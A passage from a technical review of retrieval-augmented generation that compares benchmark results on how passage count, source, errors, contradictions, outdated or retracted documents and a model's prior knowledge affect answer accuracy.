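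The results for Mistral Nemo show how much *a* can differ between models. With only the page that contained the answer, Mistral Nemo was right 84.8% of the time, close to Qwen3.5-9B's 87.6%. Five copies of that page lowered Mistral Nemo's accuracy to 80.8% but didn't change Qwen's. When four other retrieved pages accompanied the answer page instead of extra copies, Mistral Nemo fell to 73.9% and Qwen to 81.3%. This may be why summaries helped Mistral Nemo and no other model.

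The best number of passages depends on the retriever. If it usually ranks the passage containing the answer first, further passages mostly add distraction. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy peaked at one or two documents with the study's own retriever and at about three with the vector retriever ColBERT. With BM25, the weakest of the three, accuracy was still rising at five. *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) trains a program to predict the best number for each question, which improved the answers over using a fixed number.

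The total amount of text also matters. Ministral-8B wrote "NONE" for about 30% of questions with a budget of 500 tokens and for 11% with 10,000. But its answers became 4 to 5% less similar to the reference answers as the budget rose from 2,500 to 10,000 tokens, and exact matches were most common at about 2,500. Bennani and Moslonka point out that the point at which more text stops helping would differ for another model.

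A tight budget can also keep the answer from reaching the model after the retriever has found it. *Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) examined 7,739 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had found every needed paragraph. For 27% of them, the system lost the answer when fitting the text into the budget. The paper therefore recommends checking what reaches the model as well as what the retriever finds.

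A passage's position in the prompt may also affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues reported in *Lost in the Middle* (2023) that models use passages at the beginning and end of the prompt better than those in the middle. Adding passages puts more of them in the middle. But Trappolini and colleagues found that position hardly mattered in ordinary sets of five passages.

### Compared with source and relevance

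Most changes in passage size, form or number shift accuracy by a few points, as long as the answer stays in the prompt. The choice of source can matter far more. On PubMedQA, GPT-3.5 scored 36 points higher with PubMed than with Wikipedia. Relevance had a similar effect: GPT-4o-mini scored 33 points higher with the abstract a question came from than with a random one.

How finely documents are cut has effects almost this large when it determines whether the answer reaches the model. Qwen3.5-9B scored more than 20 points lower with the BM25 extracts, which left out the answer almost half the time. The largest reported effect of cutting is the 37-point rise in fully accurate answers about nose surgery. Those questions often depend on timing and exceptions, so careful cuts may be especially helpful for them, but the experiment was small and didn't control how much text the model saw.

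## Errors, contradictions and outdated statements in the documents

A passage can match the question, contain an answer and still be false. A model that relies on the doctored Cochrane abstract, for example, will conclude that antiplatelet drugs raise mortality. Most false passages have more ordinary causes. Someone mistypes a dose, a knowledge base keeps a guideline after a new one replaces it, or a journal retracts a paper after a hospital has copied it. People can also plant false documents, which security researchers study as a separate problem.

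### Why faithfulness can work against truth

When a retrieved passage contradicts a model's parametric knowledge, the model has to follow one or the other. Prompts usually tell it to follow the passage, but that instruction also makes it repeat any errors in the passage. If the passage is false, the model can answer correctly only by departing from it.

Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly without retrieval, and 95% of the retrieved passages are right. If it always follows the passages, it answers 95% of the questions correctly. Detecting and ignoring every false passage would add only three points. If half the passages are false, always following them gives 50% accuracy, which is worse than no retrieval, and ignoring the false ones would raise accuracy to 80%.

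Models don't follow either policy consistently. According to *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2024), they readily accept coherent evidence that contradicts what they have learned, but when the evidence is mixed, they favour the part that agrees with what they have learned. A user's claims can also sway a model towards a third answer. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier tests left out this three-way conflict.

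### Five models with damaged documents

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how much accuracy models lose when the documents contain errors. They turned each of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a broad academic test, into a short reference article. They then used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to make twelve damaged copies of each article, with four kinds of damage at three levels (subtle, moderate and obvious). An article with a factual error names a wrong option as the correct answer. An article with a contradiction gives the right answer but also says that another option is correct. The other two kinds of damage are numerical typing errors and irrelevant text.

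Five models answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, which makes 52,500 answers. Besides the twelve kinds of damaged article, the conditions were no articles, clean articles only, and the whole mixed knowledge base of 182,546 articles. All versions sat in one index, and a filter limited each search to the version under test. The retriever returned five articles, and the prompt contained no warning about errors. Yang and colleagues define the damage to model *M* from errors of type *t* and severity *s* as

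$$\Delta(M,t,s)=\text{Acc}(M,\text{clean})-\text{Acc}(M,t,s)$$

The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three levels of severity.

| Articles | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual errors | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
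| Contradictions | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numerical errors | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Mixed | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Factual errors in the retrieved articles lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 70 points and Opus 4.6's by 25, and pushed all five models below their no-retrieval baselines. Contradictions pushed every model except Opus 4.6 below its baseline. Qwen3-32B answered more questions correctly than Opus 4.6 without articles, but scored 45 points lower than Opus 4.6 when the articles contained factual errors, so its ability to answer without retrieval did not protect it from those errors.

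The severity of factual errors hardly mattered, with each model's scores at the three levels falling within about three points of each other. Four of the five models scored lowest when contradictions were moderate. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41% with moderate contradictions and about 56% with subtle or obvious ones. Claude 3 Haiku produced the levels from instructions and no human checked them, so the "moderate" contradictions may just have been the most convincing.

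No ordinary knowledge base is false throughout. If a share *x* of the questions bring up only articles with factual errors and the rest bring up clean ones, accuracy is

$$A(x)=(1-x)\,A_{\text{clean}}+x\,A_{\text{false}}$$

Retrieval stops improving accuracy when this equals the no-retrieval baseline. That happens when the share of false articles reaches 24% for Qwen3-32B, 27% for Sonnet 4, 46% for DeepSeek R1, 79% for Llama 3.1 8B and 84% for Opus 4.6. The threshold is high for Llama because its accuracy without retrieval is low, and for Opus because false articles mislead it less often. These thresholds are too high for most real systems because clean articles rarely bring a model's accuracy close to 100%.

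### Articles that give away the answer

Llama scored 98.6% with the clean articles because each one repeats the test question, lists all four options and states which letter is correct. The score shows that the retriever found the right article and that Llama could copy a letter from it, but not how much a clean knowledge base would help with questions that weren't used to write the documents.

The articles with factual errors state wrong answers to the test questions and present their information as coming from authoritative references. Few real documents support one wrong answer so directly. The drops of 25 to 71 points are therefore best used to compare models, which is also how Yang and colleagues intend the benchmark to be used. Even that comparison is rough, because the models ran on different services.

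The result for irrelevant text is much weaker than the main text suggests by describing this damage as replacing the content with uninformative filler. Llama scored 96.3% with the subtle version and 96.7% with the moderate one, compared with 42.3% with no articles, so the articles must still have contained the answer. The appendix confirms that the damage consists of two or three off-topic sentences at the end of an article that still names the correct option.

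Yang and colleagues conclude that off-topic content seems easier to discard than fluent misinformation. Their experiment shows only that a few off-topic sentences do little harm when the model also has text containing the answer. It doesn't test passages that lack the answer, which lowered accuracy considerably in other studies. Even in Yang's experiment, the most off-topic sentences reduced Llama's score to 89.1%, perhaps because they made the article harder for the retriever to find.

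The numerical errors have a similar flaw. They change a digit in the correct answer but leave its letter in place, and the scoring counts only the letter. The test would therefore miss a serious error in a written reply, such as a drug dose of 1,000 mg instead of 100 mg. Many MMLU questions also have no number in the answer.

Accuracy with the mixed knowledge base was 75% to 95%, even though about 79% of the retrieved articles were damaged copies. However, only three of the thirteen versions of each article, the ones with factual errors, omit the right answer. Three more give both a right and a wrong answer, and the other seven still name the correct option. Yang and colleagues are therefore right to warn against treating the mixed score as a worst case.

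The no-retrieval baselines are also odd, because Opus 4.6 (2026) scored eight points below Sonnet 4 (2025). The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each response. If it did so literally, a response beginning "Based on" would count as B. Such errors would affect the baselines and therefore the claim that a model's own knowledge doesn't predict its resistance to false documents.

### Plausible errors and confident models

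An earlier benchmark, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), collected 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a real document that contained the answer. It then altered the answers in the documents to varying degrees, for example by multiplying a dose by a factor from 0.1 to 10. The table covers only cases in which either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both.

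| Model | Followed a true passage | Followed a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 90% | 31% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86% | 49% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 61% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 63% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus were equally good at using true passages, but GPT-4o replaced a correct answer with a false one from a passage about twice as often as Claude 3 Opus did. A test with only true passages would not have shown this difference.

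False values close to the truth were the most persuasive. For example, one document gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation as 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document. When the document was altered to give 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg, but when it was altered to give 3, 12 or 300 mg, GPT-4o still answered 20 mg. This pattern suggests that the doctored risk ratio of 1.24 is more likely to mislead a model than one of 12.4 would be.

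Wu and colleagues also measured each model's confidence, defined as the probability it assigned to its own answer before it saw the document. For every ten percentage points of added confidence, the chance of following the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the type of question. Models are therefore most likely to accept a document's errors on subjects they know poorly, which is also where they most need retrieval.

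The obvious factual errors in RAGStress did about as much harm as the subtle ones, which doesn't fit this pattern. Even an unlikely option in a multiple-choice question is one of four that the examiner considered plausible enough to include, whereas a tenfold dose or a comical surname stands out.

GPT-4 followed the documents somewhat less when the prompt allowed it to use its own judgment than when the prompt required strict adherence. This helps when the documents are false, but it may also lead a model to disregard true ones.

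Wu and colleagues tested a remedy that kept a model's original answer if the model was relatively more confident in it than in the answer it gave with the document. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, in a calculation that gives true and false documents equal weight, but the rate at which it wrongly kept its own answer also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. By these figures, the remedy improves accuracy only if the document is the one that is wrong in roughly a quarter or more of the conflicts between the two.

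Adding four related documents had mixed results. GPT-4o followed the false passage in 38% of cases instead of 58%, and followed true passages only about three percentage points less often. Claude 3 Opus followed the false passage 5 points less often, but its rate of following the true one fell by 12 points.

### Web pages that disagree

Ordinary searches often return true and false passages together. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) pairs 1,840 real web pages, averaging 2,347 words, on 81 health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. One page in each pair agrees with the scientific evidence and the other contradicts it. The models had to answer yes or no, and the table gives their accuracy in percent.

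| Model | No page | True page | False page | Both, true first | Both, false first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.5 | 97.5 | 64.5 | 94.5 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 80.2 | 95.5 | 42.3 | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Meditron3-8B | 82.4 | 91.1 | 60.8 | 79.6 | 79.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 | 59.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 76.7 | 54.7 | 66.0 | 68.5 |

The prompt included an instruction to answer from the page, so a model that always followed it would have scored 0% with the false page. GPT-4o did not follow it in almost two-thirds of cases. Zhang and colleagues count such resistance as a strength, though a hospital that requires every answer to follow its own protocol might consider it a fault.

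GPT-4o scored higher with both pages in the prompt than with neither, while the three open models scored lower. The order of the pages changed GPT-4o's score by 13 points and Meditron3-8B's by almost nothing, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with the false page first. Developers therefore can't assume one order suits every model.

Meditron3-8B is a version of Llama-3.1-8B with further medical training. The two models had similar accuracy without a page, but Meditron3-8B scored 21 points higher with the true page and 23 points higher with the false one. For this pair, medical training seems to have improved the model's use of documents more than its stored knowledge. The study's second medical model, based on Qwen2.5-7B, also made better use of true pages than the original model, but it was worse at resisting false ones.

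The baselines call for some caution because the correct answer is "no" in 73.5% of the cases. A program that always answered "no" would come within ten points of every model here. That imbalance may also explain why a true page lowered the scores of Llama and Qwen. If a long page about a treatment made them more likely to answer "yes", they would have lost points regardless of what the page said about the evidence.

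Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *Contradictions in Context*, studied disagreement between research papers. They took 8,856 questions about 1,476 medicines from Australian patient leaflets and searched PubMed for abstracts published between 1975 and 2025. Five models answered from five abstracts, chosen because they were most similar to the question, contradicted the other abstracts most, or contradicted them least.

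They report that contradictory abstracts lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words, by 18.2% on average, but the scores in their table give an average fall of about 12%. More importantly, about three-quarters of that fall also occurs with the least contradictory abstracts, so it has some other cause, probably that these abstracts fit the question less well. The average score is 0.131 with the most similar abstracts, 0.118 with the least contradictory and 0.114 with the most contradictory.

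The set of similar abstracts also favoured recent papers, because the ranking formula gave them extra points. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of contradiction from the effects of relevance and age. Word overlap with a leaflet is also a poor test of truth.

### A claim that appears several times

Schuster and colleagues found that models give extra weight to an identical table shown twice. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (January 2026) tested whether rewording the repeated text changes this effect, using 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and 15,058 passages from the web.

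For a sample of 200 questions, each model received passages that opposed its original answer, either independent passages or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Independent passages | Paraphrases of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

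In all four models, paraphrases changed more answers than independent passages did, although paraphrases add no evidence. For the first one or two passages, however, independent passages were more persuasive.

The number of passages may explain part of this. The tests allowed up to ten passages, and a model can write any number of paraphrases, but a question has on average fewer than five independent web passages on each side. If the web passages ran out sooner, they had fewer chances to change an answer. About three-quarters of them were also weak, with no citations or expert testimony, and a fluent paraphrase may read better.

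When the prompt began with one passage on each side, the models changed their answers less often and repetition influenced them less. In that setup, independent passages influenced Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did. Naphade suggests removing near-duplicates and retrieving opposing views. The questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment measures persuasion rather than accuracy, but repetition would presumably also make a false claim more persuasive when many sites have copied it.

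Asking a model which passage influenced its answer is not a reliable way to find out. Llama-3.1-70B identified the correct passage, meaning the one whose removal would have changed its answer most, in only 26% of cases.

### Outdated passages and the use of dates

In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a test from outdated passages by comparing monthly copies of Wikipedia. Where a fact had changed, they wrote a question about it and kept both the old sentence and the new one. They gave three models the current date and the date of each passage, and told them to prefer the most recent information.

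The table compares prompts with four passages each. It shows the percentages of correct and wrong answers. In the remaining cases, the model said it didn't know.

| Passages | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current one, three distractors | 92.7 / 4.6 | 88.4 / 5.2 | 76.2 / 4.1 |
| Current one, outdated one, two distractors | 80.8 / 14.6 | 68.5 / 19.4 | 53.7 / 19.9 |
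| The same, newest first | 88.0 / 9.4 | 68.7 / 24.3 | 40.8 / 35.9 |
| The same, oldest first | 74.4 / 20.1 | 64.2 / 22.6 | 61.7 / 13.4 |

Replacing one distractor with an outdated passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 22 points and at least tripled the share of wrong answers. The dates and the instruction did not prevent this. They may have helped, but every prompt included them, so the experiment doesn't show by how much.

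Sorting passages by date helped Llama-3.1-70B when the newest came first and Qwen2.5-7B when the newest came last. If the models had reasoned from the dates, the order should have mattered little. Qwen apparently gave more weight to whichever passage came last.

Ouyang and colleagues also asked the models which passages were up to date. Llama-3.1-70B answered 93% of the questions correctly when it judged both the current and the outdated passage correctly, and 25% when it misjudged both. When it identified the outdated passage but didn't recognise the new one as current, 36% of its answers were wrong.

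It is hard to keep outdated documents out of search results without also losing current ones. With a plain keyword search, the top five results included a current passage for 87% of the questions and an outdated one for 88%. When the ranking penalised older documents, the share of questions with an outdated passage fell to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%. A document's age is only a rough sign of whether its content still holds. The Cochrane review of antiplatelet drugs, with its last search in 2011, would rank lower under such a penalty even if no later trial had changed the result.

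The Wikipedia test is unusually hard for a retriever because the old and new passages are almost identical. Medical guidelines change in a similar way between editions, with greater consequences. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of the cancer drug sacituzumab govitecan. After the drug lost its US approval for urothelial cancer, the 2025 European urology guideline dropped its recommendations for it. A system that still searched the previous edition could recommend the drug and cite a genuine guideline in support.

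Parametric knowledge may not correct such an answer, because the model may have learned from the same old edition. Including a current guideline in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that models sometimes stick to outdated knowledge and sometimes rely too much on a flawed text.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) compares earlier and current editions of guidelines to find recommendations that changed substantially. It tests what models know, but the same pairs of recommendations would suit a retrieval experiment. Researchers could give a model the old recommendation, the new one or both, each with and without dates, to measure how the dates affect its answers.

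### Retracted papers

A retraction is even harder to notice than a change of guideline, since the abstract of a retracted paper may be unchanged. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted articles. In 82% of cases, GPT OSS 120B wrongly answered that the article had not been retracted. The figure was 84% for Gemma 3 27B and 88% for DeepSeek R1 72B. When a model did identify a retraction, it often gave a wrong reason for it.

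The models rarely labelled a sound article as retracted. Given titles and abstracts, they made only 28 such errors in a comparison set of 34,070 sound articles. They seem to treat an article as valid unless they have learned otherwise. Thelwall tested whether the models could identify retracted articles, not how they answered questions with a retracted paper in the prompt, but a model that can't recognise a retraction has no basis for discounting the paper.

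A model's training may not correct an error in a retrieved document. In an example from *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), the small open model OLMo-3-7B confidently repeated a claim without accounting for its later retraction. If a retrieved passage contains the same claim, it agrees with the model's parametric knowledge, so a method that looks for conflict between the two will find none. Checking the knowledge base against a current list of retractions avoids this problem, but only if the check is repeated, because a journal can retract a paper years after it was added.

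## What the model already knows

The same passages can help one model and harm another, depending on whether each model would have answered correctly without them. GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered no to the question about antiplatelet drugs, so the Cochrane abstract could only help it. A model that already answers yes gains only a source to cite from the abstract, and a distractor could still mislead it.

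### The condition for a net gain

Suppose that a model answers a share *a* of the questions correctly without retrieval. Retrieval then corrects a share *f* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *h* of its right ones. The new accuracy is *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*f*, and subtracting *a* leaves the gain:

$$\text{gain}=(1-a)f-ah$$

The gain is positive only if

$$\frac{f}{h}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is the odds of a correct answer without retrieval, which are 1 for a model that is right half the time and 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time. If the passages correct 30% of wrong answers and make 5% of right ones wrong, *f*/*h* is 6. The weaker model gains 12.5 points (0.5 × 0.30 − 0.5 × 0.05), while the stronger one loses 1.5 (0.1 × 0.30 − 0.9 × 0.05). Retrieval leaves accuracy unchanged when the model's accuracy without it is *f*/(*f* + *h*), here 86%.

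Both *f* and *h* vary with the documents and the model. Better coverage raises *f*, distractors raise *h*, and a model that resists false passages has a lower *h*. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, each clean article stated the correct option, so *f* was close to 1 and *h* close to 0. The gain was therefore nearly 1 − *a*, or 56 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 13 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The prompt affects *h* too. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model told to answer only from the passages was about six points more accurate with no passages than with the ones it retrieved. With retrieval, it missed eight questions that it had answered correctly alone, and in all eight cases the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. For example, it named the San Francisco 49ers as Colin Kaepernick's football team when it had no passages, but replied "Not enough information" when it had them. When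 given three true passages on other subjects, it abstained in all 147 runs, so *h* was 100%.

### Counting corrected and spoiled answers

Most studies report only the net change. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, counted both kinds of change for small models answering general-knowledge questions. The table shows three sizes of Qwen2.5. "Answer passage" means that the first passage contained the words of the reference answer. Figures are percentages, except the net changes, which are in percentage points and follow from the formula.

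| | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passages | 9.0 | 13.6 | 18.5 |
| Vector retrieval: wrong answers corrected | 4.6 | 6.2 | 8.0 |
| Vector retrieval: right answers spoiled | 64.0 | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| Vector retrieval: net change | −1.6 | −1.9 | −3.0 |
| Answer passage: wrong answers corrected | 10.0 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
| Answer passage: right answers spoiled | 57.0 | 45.6 | 41.6 |
| Answer passage: net change | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.2 |

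Without retrieval, the 7B model answered fewer than one in five questions correctly, yet vector retrieval lowered its accuracy further. With these values of *f* and *h*, retrieval would have helped only if the model's baseline had been below 13.5%. In a pilot test, the 3B model scored 19.5% without passages and 12.0% when told to answer from them. Telling it that it could rely on its own knowledge raised the score only to 12.5%.

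Pandey concludes that small models fail mainly because they can't use what they retrieve. The answer passages are weak evidence for this, because a passage qualified if it merely contained the right words. The knowledge base held only about 2% of English Wikipedia but had a qualifying passage for 76% of the questions. Many of these passages probably contained a matching name or year without answering the question. The scoring also required an exact match, and accepting wordier answers would have raised the 7B model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

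### One guideline and five models

*A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 50 questions written from the German guideline on oral cancer. Each model answered the questions with and without the five best passages from that guideline. An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 against a reference answer. It also flagged hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the reference or established knowledge, or invented details.

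| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Change | Answers with hallucinated content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 3.40 | 4.34 | +0.94 | 36% → 4% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 3.52 | 4.38 | +0.86 | 64% → 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.62 | 4.34 | +0.72 | 58% → 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.08 | 4.44 | +0.36 | 26% → 2% |
| GPT-5 | 4.18 | 4.48 | +0.30 | 28% → 4% |

On average, accuracy rose by 0.64 points (95% interval 0.47 to 0.80) and the share of answers with hallucinated content fell from 42% to 4%. The accuracy gains of the two strongest models were not statistically significant.

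Strong models have less room to improve because a rating can't exceed 5, but that doesn't explain the whole pattern. The three weaker models closed 52% to 59% of the gap to a perfect score, while the two stronger ones closed less than 40%. The pattern was much less clear on 25 further questions from the same guideline, where DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS all gained between 1.20 and 1.24 points and GPT-5 gained 0.64.

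Vollmer and colleagues relied on an automated judge because their experts could tell the two kinds of answer apart. When three surgeons guessed whether an answer had used the guideline, they were right 98.5% of the time, even after the researchers had removed the citations. The judge's ratings were within one point of the experts' in 95.7% of cases. The researchers point out that this agreement doesn't rule out bias, because the judge's ratings could favor answers that sound like the guideline, as the experts' ratings do.

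Such a preference is unlikely to explain so large a fall in hallucinated content, but the prompt and questions made hallucination more likely. The prompt asked for recommendation grades where possible, and 17 of the 50 questions were about the strength of a recommendation or its evidence. A model without the guideline has to recall such a grade or make one up. Answers with retrieval were also shorter, averaging 264 words instead of 484, which left less room for errors. The reduction in hallucinated content remained large after the researchers adjusted for length.

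Coverage was also nearly ideal, because the questions came from the same guideline that served as the knowledge base. The search returned the needed section among its top five passages for 92% of the questions. The results therefore measure what a model gains from having the right document, and a hospital's mixed collection would probably help less.

### Cardiology questions and fourteen models

*Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on 449 multiple-choice questions for American cardiologists. The knowledge base held 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents, and each model received up to 15 passages. The table gives accuracy in percent for eight of the fourteen models.

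| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.9 | 88.1 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.9 | 84.9 | 4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.6 | 86.0 | 9.4 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 73.7 | 78.0 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 73.3 | 83.1 | 9.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.0 | 72.6 | 23.6 |
| Cohere Command | 32.3 | 50.6 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 57.5 | 32.6 |

All fourteen models improved, nine of them significantly. The other five, whose gains could be due to chance, included the open models DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large 2 and the proprietary GPT-4o. Openness doesn't explain the differences, since both open and proprietary models gained little.

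Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 32.6 points, but partly for a reason unrelated to cardiology. Without passages, it chose answer A too often, and retrieval removed this bias.

Baseline accuracy doesn't fully determine the gain from retrieval either. Mistral Large 2 and Claude 3 Opus started less than a point apart, but Claude 3 Opus gained more than twice as much. Each model reworded the questions into its own search queries, so a model that wrote better queries also received better passages. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) describes a similar difference on French trivia. With a web search tool, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy rose from 47% to 79%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 51% to 63%.

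### Why the weakest models don't always gain most

The weakest model does not always gain the most, as it would if *f* and *h* were the same for every model. Pandey's results show this, and so do those of Nourbakhsh and colleagues, whose weakest model on examination questions, Mistral-7B, lost the most from PubMed passages. A weak model has many errors to correct, but it may also be poor at finding the answer in a passage.

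In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied this by training models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. On multiple-choice questions, retrieval raised accuracy more in larger models and in those with more training. However, it raised the probability the models gave to the correct answer more in smaller models. Both results can hold because a passage can make the right answer more probable while making a wrong option even more probable.

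These models are all far smaller than most of those in the cardiology study. The gain from retrieval may therefore grow with a model's ability at first, as *f* rises and *h* falls, and shrink later, when few errors remain. No single experiment here covers that whole range of ability.

Singh and colleagues also found that documents from the models' own training data still provided 72% to 92% of the benefit of new documents. A model thus cannot always use a fact that appeared in its training data. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* reports a similar result for Gemini 3 and GPT-5, based on ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Many of the models' errors concerned facts that they had stored but failed to recall. A passage can correct such an error by serving as a reminder.

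### Rare facts

Training data repeat some facts thousands of times and mention others once. Mallen and colleagues (2023) studied how the benefit of retrieval depends on the popularity of a question's subject, and their work is part of the evidence that retrieval helps most with rarely discussed subjects. These subjects have a low *a* in the formula, so retrieval has more errors to correct and fewer right answers to spoil.

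Wang and Chen found a similar gradient in medicine. Without retrieval, GPT-5 correctly answered 59.1% of questions from the least-cited Cochrane reviews and 79.1% of questions from the most-cited. GPT-4o-mini answered about half correctly when fewer than 10 papers had cited the review, and almost 80% when over 100 had. Older reviews have had more time to collect citations, but accuracy didn't rise steadily with age, so age doesn't explain the gradient.

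With the earlier example values (*f* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.05), retrieval would add 9.3 points to GPT-5's accuracy on the least-cited reviews but only 2.3 on the most-cited. These figures are calculated rather than measured, since Wang and Chen didn't report the effect of retrieval by citation count.

Little-cited reviews may also be harder because more of them find no usable trials. Such reviews probably attract fewer citations, and models do badly on them. GPT-5 was right in 75% of cases where the correct answer was "yes" but only 37% where it was "no evidence". Comparing citation groups separately for each correct answer would show how much of the accuracy gradient remains.

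In *Connectomics Informed by Large Language Models*, Thompson, He and colleagues (2025) tested familiar and unfamiliar subjects more directly. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether bundles of nerve fibres connect pairs of brain regions. They took 100 pairs from a standard map of the brain and 100 from a much finer map published in 2016, when more than half of its regions were new.

| Regions and prompt | Without documents | With documents |
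|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar, reasoning step by step | 72% | 80% |
| Unfamiliar, immediate answer | 73% | 70% |
| Familiar | 82% to 91%, depending on the prompt | 80.5% |

Documents helped the model with unfamiliar brain regions when it reasoned before answering. When it had to answer immediately, the documents led it to report more connections that weren't in the reference atlas. With familiar regions, the model did slightly worse with passages from neuroscience papers than with any prompt that left them out, although the passages let it cite its sources.

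These tests differ in their documents as well as in how familiar the regions are. The documents for the unfamiliar regions described where each region lies, while those for the familiar regions were research papers that might mention the connection itself. The atlas also has gaps. It lacks a well-documented link between the parahippocampal gyrus and the posterior cingulate, so GPT-4 Turbo lost a point for what was probably a correct answer.

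### Recent facts, private documents and local rules

A model cannot have learned a fact that became public after its training. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, wrote 200 multiple-choice questions based on news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 and another 200 on widely known facts. Five commercial models answered with and without their makers' search tools and could also choose "not enough information". The table shows accuracy on the news questions, counting abstentions as errors.

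| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37% | 83% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32% | 59% |
| Mistral Small | 39% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19% | 26% |

Every model scored at least 98.5% on the widely known facts without search, so searching could have added at most 1.5 points. On the news, searching added 46 points for GPT-5 mini and 59 for Grok 4 Fast. Greater accuracy on textbook facts evidently doesn't reduce a model's need for documents about last week's news.

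Mistral Small gained little because it used the search tool on only 39 of 191 news questions. It got 38 of those 39 right. Claude 3.5 Haiku's low scores are harder to interpret because a second call to the model turned its first response into a choice and may have recorded some answers as abstentions.

A company's private files are also absent from a model's training data, so *a* is close to zero on questions that only those files can answer. The model then has almost no correct answers for retrieval to turn wrong, and the gain is about equal to *f*. Wang and colleagues tested such a case with a fictional company, and accuracy depended on whether the search could find the needed files among many others.

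Local rules are different because a model may have learned another place's rule. Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, wrote 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on stroke and one on narrowed neck arteries. GPT-4o-mini answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without the guidelines and 57.6% with them, and its share of wrong answers fell from 32.9% to 15.3%. The remaining answers were inaccurate but unlikely to cause harm.

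With the guidelines, the best of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was fully correct on only 70.6% of the questions. The researchers traced 80% of all wrong answers to the search, which, for example, failed to distinguish passages on surgery from passages on stents. Both guidelines are public, so GPT-4o-mini may have been trained on them. Its accuracy without documents could be even lower for a hospital's unpublished protocol.

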